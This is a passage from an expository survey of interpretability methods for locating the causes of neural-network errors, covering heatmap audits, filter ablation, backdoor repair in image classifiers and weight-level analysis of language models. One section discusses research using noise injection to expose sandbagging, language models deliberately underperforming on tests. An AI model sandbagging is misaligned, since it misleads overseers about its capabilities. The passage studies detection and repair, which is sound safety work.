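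The two VGG networks also had a fault that nobody had planted. Images that people rated as authentic also tended to get high ratings for quality, with a correlation of 0.84. Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of each score that quality could account for and checked whether the predictions still tracked authenticity. The remaining correlation was 0.01 for VGG-16 and 0.03 for VGG-19, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other networks, so the VGG networks had essentially learned to predict quality. This simple statistical check on the outputs exposed the problem, not the Grad-CAM heatmaps, which still had a stability of 0.99. The VGG heatmaps did differ from those of the other networks, but that difference alone wouldn't have shown that the networks were predicting quality.

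The stability is also less impressive than it sounds, because the convolutional layers that Grad-CAM uses were identical in every run. Only the small network on top could change the heatmap. The researchers also removed some feature maps before drawing the heatmaps, and they chose which to remove based on the maps' effect on the same images.

The heatmaps could all be faithful even though they disagree between networks, because the networks may really use different parts of the image. Two networks can each have a correlation of about 0.6 with human ratings while making quite different predictions. Consistent with this, averaging the predictions of all 60 trained models raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73, which would be unlikely if they all used the same information. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that heatmaps from a successful model are weak evidence about how people judge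 authenticity. Similar accuracy is also no reason to apply one network's explanation to another.

### Whether the fault is visible, and whether anyone suspects it

Heatmaps work best when the fault occupies a visible region of the image and the investigator already has that region in mind. To confirm that a network relies on a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend in the 2022 study drawing heatmaps for images that contain the cue, and for the label associated with it. The investigator therefore has to guess both the cue and the label first. A missing class or a wrong training label has no region to highlight, and a blurred background has one but looks unremarkable.

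The aeroplane borders are a partial exception, because nobody suspected them. But they were visible and appeared in the same place in many photographs, and finding them took an automatic comparison of many heatmaps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) later developed this idea. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance to each network, and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between networks across a whole dataset. However, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that heatmap-based audits can miss cues that move around, appear alongside different objects or affect only a subset of the images.

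A missing cue can also cause an error. If most dogs in the training data have a coloured patch, the network may fail to recognise a dog without one, and a heatmap of that photograph can't highlight the missing patch. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) looks for the cause in the training images, by highlighting the regions that most influenced a prediction. The researchers planted a patch that the network could associate with "dog", varied how common it was in training, and added it to test photographs of ships. As the patch became more common, the network mistook more of these ships for dogs, and a larger share of the highest-scoring pixels fell on the patch.

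*Hide and Seek* (2026) uses the same kind of gradual change to test explanations. The researchers added a coloured block, with a different colour for each label, to between 0% and 100% of the training images in steps of ten percentage points, and trained a separate classifier at each step. As the block became more common, the classifiers relied less on the real content of the images. A faithful explanation should give that content steadily lower scores, so the test measures the correlation between the scores and the classifiers' reliance on the content. This is more demanding than checking whether a heatmap highlights a planted tag, because a method that highlights any conspicuous object would pass that simpler test even if the network ignored the tag.

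## Changing weights to find the cause of image misclassifications

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, mislabels more than 10,000 of the 50,000 photographs in the validation set. Nobody planted these errors, so there is no known cause to check an explanation against. Several groups have looked for the weights responsible by changing some of the network's weights and testing whether it then labels the photograph correctly.

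### Scoring filters by the gradient of the loss

In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022) score a network's filters instead of the image's pixels and call the result parameter saliency. For a photograph with a known correct label, the calculation has three steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, and ignore its sign.
2. Average the results over the nₖ weights in each convolutional filter k: sₖ = (1/nₖ) Σᵢ |∂L/∂wᵢ|.
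3. Subtract the filter's average score over the whole validation set, μₖ, and divide by its standard deviation, σₖ: ŝₖ = (sₖ − μₖ)/σₖ.

The third step is necessary because filters in early layers have large gradients on almost every photograph. Suppose an early filter has a gradient of 0.50 on one photograph, with an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A deep filter has a gradient of 0.08, with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The early filter's standardised score is 1 and the deep filter's is 6. The method therefore picks out filters that are unusually important for this photograph.

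Computing the score requires the correct label, because the loss depends on it. The method therefore can't help someone who has a strange output and doesn't know the right answer. Using the correct label also means that a high score identifies a filter where slight changes to the weights could bring the output closer to that label, which may not be a filter that produced the wrong one.

Ignoring the sign causes another problem. Suppose a filter detects dorsal fins but responds too weakly, so the network misses a shark. The filter gets a high score because strengthening its weights would reduce the loss, but setting them to zero would remove evidence of the shark.

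Levin and colleagues found that misclassified photographs have higher scores on average than correctly classified ones. They take this as support for the idea that high-scoring filters are malfunctioning, but I would expect the same result from the arithmetic alone. With the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the correct label's logit is the probability of that label minus 1. Its size is 0.01 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and 0.96 when that probability is 0.04. The gradients of all the weights depend on the gradients with respect to the logits, so they tend to be larger when the network is wrong.

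### Switching off the highest-scoring filters

A better test is to remove the filters. Levin and colleagues set the weights of the highest-scoring filters to zero, along with the biases that follow them, so that each filter's feature map was zero everywhere. They did this separately for every validation photograph that ResNet-50 misclassified.

Zeroing the 100 highest-scoring filters reduced the network's confidence in the wrong label by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. Zeroing the lowest-scoring filters had no effect on that confidence. So the high-scoring filters do affect the output.

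It was much less successful at finding filters whose removal corrects the output. Zeroing about 30 filters worked best, but corrected only 12% of the errors. Confidence in the correct label rose by less than two percentage points, peaking at about 20 filters, and then declined. Most of the confidence that the wrong label lost must have gone to other wrong labels. Even zeroing the lowest-scoring filters corrected some photographs, presumably because some errors are so marginal that almost any disturbance changes the answer.

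Levin and colleagues also tried adjusting the filters instead of removing them. They took one gradient step on a single misclassified photograph, changing only certain filters. Updating the top 150 filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many photographs as updating the whole network. This is partly expected, because they had selected the filters for their large gradients, and a gradient step reduces the loss fastest where gradients are large.

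The effect on other photographs is more informative. For each misclassified photograph, they found the ten misclassified photographs in a separate collection with the most similar filter scores. Updating the high-scoring filters on the original photograph corrected more of these ten than updating random or low-scoring filters did. They used the labels of the ten photographs to find them, but not to update the filters.

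Most of the neighbours were confusions between the same two labels, in either direction. A Great Pyrenees mistaken for a kuvasz, another large white dog, had neighbours with the same mistake or its reverse. In another group, the network had confused beagles with basset hounds, and the photographs either showed the dog from above or left out its legs. Leg length is a major difference between the breeds, so this is a plausible reason for the errors. But the filter scores only grouped the photographs, and people then found this reason by looking at them.

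### The shark that the network called a killer whale

ResNet-50 labels a photograph of a great white shark with a seal and a boat "killer whale". Levin and colleagues looked for the pixels that gave the ten highest-scoring filters their high scores. They multiplied those ten scores by 100 to make an exaggerated set of scores, then computed how each pixel affects the distance between the real set and the exaggerated one. The resulting heatmap was bright over the seal and the boat.

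The obvious guess is that the network mistook the seal for a killer whale. They tested this by masking parts of the photograph:

| Photograph | Confidence in "killer whale" | Confidence in "great white shark" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.36% | 4.07% |
| Seal masked | 53.47% | 11.83% |
| Seal and boat masked | 24.24% | 43.93% |
| Larger bright area masked | 12.88% | 58.73% |

The label didn't change when the researchers masked the seal, but it did when they also masked the boat. Masking the parts of the photograph that were dark in the heatmap made the error worse. They also pasted the region that was bright in the heatmap onto 40 other photographs of great white sharks, and the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by an average of 3.75%. Many killer whale photographs in ImageNet contain man-made structures that resemble the boat, so the researchers suggest that the network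 may associate the label "killer whale" with sea creatures that appear alongside such structures.

This is good evidence that the surroundings contributed to the error. The pasting test is especially useful because it uses new photographs, although the average rise of 3.75% is small compared with the original 78%. The evidence for the particular combination of animal and structure is weaker, and the researchers offer it only as a possibility.

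These tests all edit the photograph and leave the weights unchanged, using the filter scores to suggest where to look. Levin and colleagues report that the scores of the ten filters fell by 80% as they masked more of the picture, and they take this as confirmation that the bright regions drive those scores. However, the gradient of the loss with respect to the "killer whale" logit is the probability of "killer whale", and that probability fell by 84%. The scores would probably have dropped a lot even if the ten filters had responded to the picture exactly as before.

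A larger experiment is some evidence that the shark example isn't a fluke. The researchers trained another ResNet-50 on half of ImageNet's training photographs and collected its errors on the other half. On average, masking the brightest regions outside the main object raised the network's confidence in the correct label and lowered its confidence in the wrong one, while masking the same number of random pixels had no significant effect.

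### Measuring the effect of many filters at once

A gradient describes a tiny change to the weights, and zeroing 30 filters is a large one. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, measured large changes directly. Their method, COAR, gives every component of a network a score for its effect on one prediction, which they call component attribution. It works as follows:

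1. Choose a random set of components, for example 5% of all the filters, and set their weights to zero.
2. Run the damaged network on the photograph and record the margin, which is the correct label's logit minus the highest logit among the other labels. A positive margin means the answer is right.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times with different random sets.
4. Use linear regression to find a score wᵢ for each component and a constant b that best predict the margins:

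margin with the set C zeroed ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢ, summed over the components not in C.

A component with a positive score helps the network predict the correct label, and one with a negative score hinders it. As with parameter saliency, computing the margin requires knowing the correct label.

Removing components in groups can detect effects that removing them singly would miss. For example, if either of two filters is enough for a margin of 1, and the margin is 0 without both, then removing one at a time changes nothing and both score 0. If each is independently missing from half of the random sets, the regression gives both a score of 0.5. The advantage is smaller when fewer components are missing. If each filter is missing from only 5% of the sets, the other is usually still present, so each scores only 0.05.

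Shah and colleagues tested the scores on new random sets that the regression hadn't used. They measured the correlation between predicted and actual margins, and compared COAR with removing components one at a time and with estimating each removal from the gradient:

| Network | Components | Random sets | Gradient estimate | One at a time | COAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
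| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weights | 200,000 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Two older methods adapted from Integrated Gradients had correlations close to zero on ResNet-50.

The result for COAR is impressive, since there was no particular reason to expect simple addition to work in such a nonlinear network. But a correlation of 0.65 means that the scores account for only about 42% of the variation in the margin. The test also zeroed 5% of ResNet-50's filters, or 1,136 of them, so it describes a heavily damaged network. With 10% zeroed, the correlation fell to 0.48. Shah and colleagues stress that the scores predict the effect of zeroing components, which isn't the same as cleanly removing them.

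### Correcting every error

If the scores are accurate, they should also show which filters to zero to correct a mistake. Shah and colleagues compared each filter's score on the misclassified photograph with its scores on a small random sample of other photographs. They then zeroed the filters that most worsened the model's prediction on this photograph relative to the others.

In one case, ResNet-50 labelled a ballpoint pen "keyboard". Zeroing three of its 22,720 filters corrected the label without changing the average margin on other photographs. The same procedure, with a separate edit for each photograph, corrected every misclassification in the ImageNet validation set. The median loss in accuracy was at most 0.2%.

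That is far better than the 12% from parameter saliency, on the same type of network. COAR's scores come from actual ablations, and their sign separates filters to remove from filters to keep. They also require much more computation, since COAR uses 100,000 damaged networks and parameter saliency uses one backward pass per photograph.

However, we can't learn much about the cause of a particular error from a method that can correct every error. There are about two trillion ways to choose three filters from 22,720, and some of them may change the answer for reasons that have little to do with the original mistake. ImageNet also contains wrong labels. Levin and colleagues show a photograph labelled "passenger car" that ResNet-50 classified as "locomotive", and they judge the network's answer to be better. Correcting every "error" therefore includes replacing some right answers with wrong ones,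 and the edits succeed there too. Shah and colleagues also reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% by zeroing eight filters, which left overall accuracy intact.

Their experiments with known cues are more informative about causes. They trained a ResNet-18 on small images in which half of the aeroplanes had a blue square, so that the square acted as a backdoor. Adding the square to test images reduced accuracy from 89% to 37%. They then computed scores for ten pairs of images, each pair showing the same image with and without the square, and used the scores to choose 25 filters to set to zero. Accuracy on images with the square rose to 84%, and accuracy on images without it changed by at most one percentage point.

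The two images in a pair differ only in the square, so the scores isolate the effect of the square. The edit also worked on images that weren't used to choose the filters, so the backdoor probably depends heavily on those 25 filters. A similar experiment used CLIP, a network that matches images with text and can mislabel an object that has a written word stuck on it. Fifteen pairs with artificial text were enough to choose 300 components, and zeroing those components raised accuracy on photographs with real handwritten or printed text from 54% to 86%.

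An investigator could do the same with the horse photograph, using pairs of images with and without the watermark. This works only once someone suspects the watermark, the same limitation heatmaps had with hospital tags.

The edits can still help when image pairs don't isolate the cue. In Waterbirds, a dataset where birds usually appear against a matching background of land or water, zeroing 210 filters raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 64% to 83%. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, zeroing 26 filters raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 47% to 85%, but overall test accuracy fell by 5%.

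### Cutting individual connections

A filter may help one later unit and mislead another, so removing it entirely mixes the two effects. Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, cut only some of a unit's outgoing connections. They take a set of images with the same label and start at the top of the network:

1. For each unit in the last hidden layer, cut its connection to the label's logit and record the change in the logit for every image.
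2. Use a t-test to check whether the average change differs from zero. If cutting the connection significantly lowers the logit, the unit is critical. If it raises the logit, the unit is harmful.
3. Move down one layer. For each unit there, cut all its connections to the critical units above, leave its other connections alone, and test the effect on the logit again.
4. Continue down to the first layer.

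The result is a graph of the connections that support a label. In one example, ResNet-18 misclassified a white wolf as a "Malamute", a breed of sled dog. The two strongest units in the graph responded to the animal's head and body.

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether these graphs are stable by weakening connections by varying amounts instead of cutting them. Over 1,000 runs, 98% to 100% of the units appeared every time. Some of this stability follows from how the t-test works. If cutting a connection changes the logit by −2, −4 and −6 on three images, halving its strength changes it by −1, −2 and −3. The average and the spread both halve, so the test gives the same result. The logit changes in exact proportion to the weakening for connections in the last layer, but only approximately for those in earlier layers.

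The test is also a poor measure of effect size, since even a tiny effect becomes significant with enough images. At the paper's 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 units with no average effect would pass by chance.

However, removing fewer than 20% of the critical units sharply reduced accuracy on the label in four ImageNet networks. Even half of the critical units made up at most 3.8% of a network's units. Ahmad and colleagues also report that switching off harmful units improved accuracy on the label and corrected wrong predictions.

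Their graphs describe how a network handles a label in general. To explain one strange output, an investigator would have to assume that the network processed that photograph in the usual way, which it might not have done. The heatmaps they derive from the graphs were more stable than those from the other methods they tried, but about equally faithful on ImageNet. They acknowledge that the method doesn't extract high-level concepts that a non-expert could interpret.

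### Repairing a network

Software engineers treat the same problem as debugging. They locate suspicious weights, change them until the misbehaviour stops, and check whether anything else has broken.

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a method called Arachne, which considers only the weights that lead into the output layer. It looks for weights with a large gradient of the loss and a large contribution to the output, meaning the weight times the activation it multiplies. A search procedure called particle swarm optimisation then tries many new values for these weights at once and moves each candidate towards the best ones found so far. It ranks candidates by

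fitness = (errors corrected + 1)/(loss on errors + 1) + (correct answers kept + 1)/(loss on correct answers + 1)

Arachne tried to correct single errors in three networks whose training had been deliberately cut short. It succeeded in 20% of runs on pictures of clothing, 37% on small photographs and 63% on traffic signs.

They also tried to repair a whole type of error, cats labelled as dogs, using five examples. The repair reduced these errors by 27.5% on the training images and 21.3% on new ones, but the network then misclassified some dogs it had recognised before. It looks as though the repair moved the boundary between the two labels without making the network any better at telling cats from dogs. Retraining on the same examples raised overall accuracy more, but almost always turned at least one of the 200 correct answers they were monitoring into an error.

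Arachne tended to select the same weights repeatedly. Over 30 attempts to correct the cat errors, it selected about five weights each time and 86 different weights in total, compared with a total of 145 for random mixtures of errors.

*Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced CARE, which intervenes on hidden units to find those that may cause a misbehaviour. It holds one unit at a fixed value, runs the network on many inputs and measures the average misbehaviour, which for a backdoor is the score of the label the attacker wants. CARE repeats this for every hidden unit it considers, then adjusts the weights of the 10% with the most influence, using the same kind of swarm search. In three image classifiers, it cut the success rate of a backdoor from over 98% to below 1%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Sun, Sun and colleagues assumed that the true trigger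 was unknown and used a reconstructed version, both to make the repair and to measure its success.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARPEN, a newer method that compares the faulty network with a clean one. It uses a fast approximation of SHAP to score every hidden activation in both networks on the same image with a trigger. It treats the layers and units whose scores differ most as the likely sources of the error, and adjusts their weights with an evolutionary search. For backdoors, the clean network is the version from before the attack. This makes the comparison very informative, but anyone who has a clean version could use it instead of repairing the faulty one.

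All three groups also ran their search on randomly chosen weights:

| Method and task | Result with chosen weights | Result with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Arachne, one traffic-sign error | Corrected in 63% of runs | Corrected in no runs |
| CARE, backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier | Attack success cut by 100% | Cut by 0.5% |
| SHARPEN, backdoor in a VGG-13 classifier | Attack success cut by 99.1% | Cut by 0.5% |

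These comparisons are the best evidence that locating the weights is worthwhile, but their results are not always as clear. In a network that predicts people's income, CARE reduced unfairness between racial groups by 72%, while adjusting random units reduced it by more than 99%. However, the random repair lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, compared with three for CARE.

Results also vary with the size of the network. When Sun, Chen and colleagues ran CARE on a VGG-16 with larger photographs, it reduced the success of three kinds of backdoor by less than 2%. SHARPEN reduced their success by 87% to nearly 100%, but in the case where it worked best, accuracy fell by 11.3%.

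### Why a correction doesn't identify the cause

The toy network shows how changing a weight can correct an error that the weight didn't cause. Its horse logit is h₁ + 2h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) responds to the horse shape and h₂ = ReLU(3x₂) responds to the watermark. We can add a rival label, "car", whose logit is 4 if the photograph contains a car and 0 otherwise. For a watermarked photograph of a car, x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. The horse logit is then 6 and the car logit is 4, so the network wrongly outputs "horse".

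Reducing the weight out of h₂ from 2 to 1 lowers the horse logit to 3 and corrects the answer. Adding 3 to the car logit's bias raises that logit to 7 and also corrects the answer, although the bias has nothing to do with watermarks.

The two edited networks differ on a photograph of a horse without a watermark, where x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 give a horse logit of 2 and a car logit of 0. The network with the halved weight still classifies it as a horse, but the one with the larger bias now has a car logit of 3 and classifies it as a car. Side effects therefore matter when using an edit to explain an error, as well as when using it to repair one. An edit that removes the error on every photograph with a watermark, and changes nothing else, is much better evidence of the cause than one that corrects a single photograph.

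Even a perfect set of tests wouldn't always identify one weight as the cause. Halving the weight that leads into h₂, from 3 to 1.5, has the same effect on every photograph as halving the weight that leads out of it. The watermark's influence depends on the product of the two weights, so there is no fact about which one caused the misclassification.

Another complication is that the repair methods change only some layers. Arachne changes only the last layer, and CARE changed only the fully connected layers in its backdoor experiments. If an earlier convolutional filter detects the trigger, these methods can still succeed by making later layers ignore it. The repair then shows a place where the signal can be blocked, rather than where the trigger is detected. Researchers have similarly found that locating a fact in a language model doesn't necessarily help with editing it.

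Sohn and colleagues question whether a neural network can sensibly be said to contain a fault. A programmer writes a mistake into a particular line of code, whereas training adjusts all the weights together, and everyone expects the trained network to make some errors. The word "fault" seems reasonable for a backdoor, because someone added it and a version of the network without it could exist. But when a network misclassifies a beagle photographed from above, the photograph may simply contain too little information, and no weight may be faulty.

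### What the located weights compute

Zeroing the three filters in the ballpoint pen example shows that they made the network less likely to label this photograph "ballpoint pen", but not what they detect. Shah and colleagues looked for hints by running the edited network on other photographs. The photographs whose margins changed most, in either direction, also contained pen-like objects. So the filters are probably related to long, thin objects, although many different computations would fit that description.

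In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) tries to name the concept before changing any weights. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Flovik trained it on the 512 activations just below the output layer of a ResNet-18 that recognises ten kinds of object. People can then name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

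To test a feature, SALVE changes the weights of the output layer. If wᵢⱼ connects activation j to label i, and cⱼ is the feature's contribution to that activation, the new weight is

w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

where α sets the strength of the change. A plus sign in place of the minus strengthens the feature.

One photograph contained both a church and a golf ball, and the network classified it as "church". Weakening the church feature changed the label to "golf ball", and so did strengthening the golf ball feature. Across the test set, weakening the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero, with little effect on other labels. This clearly shows that changing the features can control the network's output, but both labels were valid for the photograph, so the original output needed little explanation.

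A feature that responds to towers was active for churches and also for old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Weakening it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, which suggests that the network has other ways to recognise a church. Weakening the feature also slightly improved accuracy on chain saws, so it seems to count as evidence against that label, which few people would have guessed from a heatmap.

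A person still chooses the name "tower" by looking at pictures. The edit also weakens any other feature that shares activations with the tower feature, because it scales every activation that the tower feature contributes to. If activation 7 is part of both "tower" and "metal pole", suppressing the tower feature partly suppresses the metal pole feature too, and the drop in accuracy on petrol pumps could come from either.

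Flovik also suppressed whole labels by adding an offset to the activations instead of changing the weights, with similar results. The permanent weight edit is convenient for deploying the changed network, but it doesn't seem to help explain an output much more than the activation change does. Both methods act just below the output, after the network has computed the tower feature, so neither can reveal how the earlier layers detect a tower or why they respond to a petrol pump. Flovik therefore proposes extending the weight edits to deeper layers.

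## Changing weights to find where a language model's behaviour comes from

Image classifiers give one label per photograph, so researchers can easily check whether a change to the weights corrects an error. Language models produce long texts and usually have far more weights, and researchers have mostly changed their weights to find out where an ability is stored.

The simplest change is to set one weight to zero. This usually has no visible effect, but Yu, Wang and colleagues found a few exceptions, which they called super weights (*The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, 2024). Zeroing one particular weight out of about seven billion in Llama-7B left the model unable to write coherent text and reduced its score on multiple-choice questions to roughly the level of guessing. They found super weights by looking for unusually large activations.

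*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that super weights located through activation spikes are critical in two language models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. But zeroing weights selected by size alone, in two models, had no effect on any of three measures, so super weights aren't simply the largest ones. The paper concludes that the phenomenon depends on the pattern of extreme activations in each family of models.

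Such a large effect explains little about any particular output. If a model wrongly answered that the Louvre is in Rome, zeroing the super weight would prevent that answer, but it would also prevent almost every other answer. Yu and colleagues found that the super weight produces one enormous activation, which skip connections carry through the later layers, and that without it the model gives more probability to common words such as "the". That looks more like something the model needs in order to work in general than a computation about museums. A researcher who ranked weights by the total damage from removing them would rank the super weight first for every question.

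### Random noise and hidden abilities

Another crude intervention is to add random noise to all the weights at once. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) used this in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Noise normally lowers a model's score, but it could raise the score considerably in models that the researchers had instructed or trained to underperform.

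One plausible explanation is that the noise disrupts the tendency to give wrong answers before it destroys the ability to give right ones. If a model's score rises, the model must have been capable of more than its original score showed. But the noise changes every weight, so the result doesn't reveal which weights suppressed the right answers, or whether the underperformance came from an instruction or from training. A score that doesn't rise doesn't rule out underperformance, because the noise may damage the ability and the tendency to underperform together. The models in these experiments also had a known fault that someone had introduced.

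### Copying weights between two models

*Weight Patching*, introduced earlier, is much more targeted. A very small model shows why Sun and colleagues copy weights as well as activations.

Suppose a model computes h = w₁x and then y = w₂h, with input x = 1. Both weights are 1 in the base model. Further training raises only w₁, to 3, so the output rises from 1 to 3. Copying the trained w₁ into the base model also raises the output to 3, while copying w₂ does nothing because it is the same in both models. The change is therefore stored in the first component. Copying the second component's activation also raises the output to 3, which makes that component look responsible even though training did not change its weight.

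For a real language model, Sun and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Run the trained model on prompts with an instruction, such as "answer in capital letters", and on the same prompts without it. Average the difference between the internal states at one position in the text. This gives a direction v that represents the instruction.
2. Do this for several layers, and keep the layer where adding v to the base model's internal state best makes the base model follow the instruction.
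3. Give each model a score F for how closely its internal state at that layer matches v. The gap between the models on an input is G = F(trained) − F(base).
4. Copy one component's weights from the trained model into the base model, run it on the same input, and compute

share restored = [F(patched) − F(base)] / G

If the base model scores 0.2, the trained model 0.7 and the patched model 0.3, the component restores 0.1 of the 0.5 gap, or 20%.

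They tested this on six kinds of instruction, including writing without commas and writing entirely in capitals. They had started with a larger set but dropped the instructions for which the direction v was too weak to use. The main experiments used Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion weights.

For the capital-letter instruction, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly picked out MLP units in the early layers. Removing a few of the attention heads sharply reduced the trained model's performance, but copying them into the base model restored little of it. Removing the early MLP units also damaged performance, and copying them into the base model restored much more than copying the heads did. So the heads seem to collect and route a signal that the early units create. This is good evidence for the paper's main claim that a component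 can matter in the activations even when training has stored the ability elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues also traced which earlier units feed the 20 most important heads. On average, about 35% of the units found this way matched those found by weight patching, which is a lot for models with hundreds of thousands of units. Some overlap is expected, though, because both the tracing formula and the fast version of weight patching multiply each weight's change by a gradient. Units whose weights changed a lot will therefore tend to rank highly in both lists.

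The gradient estimate makes the method practical. For the largest model, testing every MLP unit exactly took about 1.77 million seconds, or 20 days, on three graphics cards, whereas the estimate took 28 seconds. Its accuracy varied by model and component. The estimated and exact lists of the top 1,000 MLP units overlapped by 80% in the smallest model, but by only 53% and 49% in the two larger ones. For the top 20 attention heads, the overlap was 66% to 68% in all three models.

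Copying one component at a time can miss abilities that depend on several components. If training had changed both w₁ and w₂ from 0 to 1, the output would rise from 0 to 1, but copying either weight alone would leave it at 0. Sun and colleagues observed collective effects of this kind, finding that no single early unit accounted for the behaviour but that removing a fairly small set of them made it collapse.

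They also used the scores to merge models, taking more of each component from whichever expert model relied on it more. This produced the best average result in three of four combinations. A merger of a coding model and an instruction-following model scored 54.0% on a test of instruction following, compared with 40.3% for simple averaging. But the instruction-following model scored only 35.5% by itself, so locating and preserving its skill can't fully explain the improvement. This makes the result weaker evidence that the scores locate skills correctly.

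Weight patching needs a second model that has the same structure but lacks the behaviour. If a model started giving a bizarre answer after an update, the earlier version would be a natural choice. There may be no suitable second model if the answer was there from the start. Sun and colleagues mention diagnosing failed or harmful training as a future use, but they tested the method only on instructions that the trained models followed correctly.

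### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition splits a single model's weights into parts. The aim is for each part to do one job and for the model to need only a few parts for any one input. The parts usually aren't individual weights, units or attention heads.

Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and the weight matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. For the input (1, 1), the output is (3, 3), and all four weights contribute. But the same matrix is also the sum of two others:

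[[2, 1], [1, 2]] = [[1.5, 1.5], [1.5, 1.5]] + [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

The first part responds only to the sum of the two inputs, and the second only to their difference. For (1, 1), the difference is zero, so removing the second part doesn't change the output. For (1, −1), the sum is zero, so removing the first part has no effect. Each part responds to one direction in the input and produces output along one direction, so each has rank one.

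The matrix can also be split by column, into [[2, 0], [1, 0]] and [[0, 1], [0, 2]]. If the layer only ever received the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), each input would need only one of these two parts, whereas it would need both of the parts above. So the best split depends on which inputs occur as well as on the weights.

The method developed in three steps. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in early 2025. Each of its parts was as large as the whole network, so it used a lot of memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from later that year, switched to rank-one parts and tested them by removing random combinations. Both were demonstrated mainly on toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied a stricter version, VPD, to a complete language model. It works roughly as follows:

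1. Give each weight matrix many rank-one parts, plus a remainder that makes the total exactly equal to the original matrix.
2. Train a second network to estimate how important each part is for each token, from 0 for "can be removed" to 1 for "must stay".
3. Weaken the parts by different amounts. A part with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full, while a part with importance 1 keeps its full strength. Choose some combinations at random, and search for others that do as much damage to the output as possible.
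4. Adjust the parts and the second network so that the output stays close to the original despite this, while using as few parts as possible for each token and using each part as rarely as possible.

VPD's main addition is a search for combinations of parts whose removal changes the output. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a simple test would classify both as unnecessary. VPD counts both as important because removing only one changes the output.

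A decomposition could also contain a separate part for every training sentence, each of which reproduces the network's output on its own sentence. Every sentence would then need just one part, but the parts would amount to a lookup table and reveal nothing about how the network works. Switching some of the supposedly unnecessary parts back on would expose this more serious problem, because the parts would interfere with each other.

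### What the parts revealed in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to and from numbers. This produced about 10,000 parts that were ever active. On average, the network needed 205 of them for each token, or about 2%.

The reconstruction isn't exact. The original model's loss on new text was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the parts at full strength but no remainder, and 2.94 with only the parts whose importance was above zero. The original model had reached a loss of about 2.94 after 12% of its training.

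The decomposition is also only moderately robust. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant parts to remove. They measured the change in the output with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320, so removing some combinations of these parts completely changes the output. They argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because a search can exploit tiny random effects in parts that are almost inactive. But they don't know how much robustness is enough, and they expect that a better decomposition could be substantially more robust.

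The parts tend to have recognisable roles. In one attention layer, one part responds to the word "it" and another to forms of the verb "to be", and together they make the model attend from the verb back to "it". The parts also usually span several attention heads. One pair makes the model attend to the most recent tokens, and removing one of these two parts reduced that attention in every head where it was strong. A researcher who removed one head at a time would see only a fraction of this mechanism.

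The most instructive example concerns the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that would still predict "her", once with the search for harmful combinations and once without:

| Parts in the explanation | Probability of "her" with only these parts | Probability with the other parts weakened in a harmful combination |
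|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Four of the six parts carry information about femaleness from "princess" to the next position through the attention in the last layer. The other two detect the verb "lost" and raise the probability of a pronoun. Together, the six parts also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they give their prediction a higher probability than the full network does, which suggests that the six-part explanation is incomplete. It leaves out computations that favour other words, and further parts that counteract those computations.

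The set of 150 parts is a better explanation by this test, but the researchers stress that it is still incomplete, and nobody has worked out what all 150 do. There is a tension between making explanations easy to follow and making them withstand testing. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much earlier research on small sets of important components has the same problem, because those studies rarely included a search for harmful combinations.

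For "The prince lost his crown", 95 of the 150 parts appeared again at the same positions. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six parts from the short explanation of "his", the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts male pronouns by default unless something counters this. If so, a wrong "his" might come from a missing signal, in which case a search for a part that actively produces the error would find nothing.

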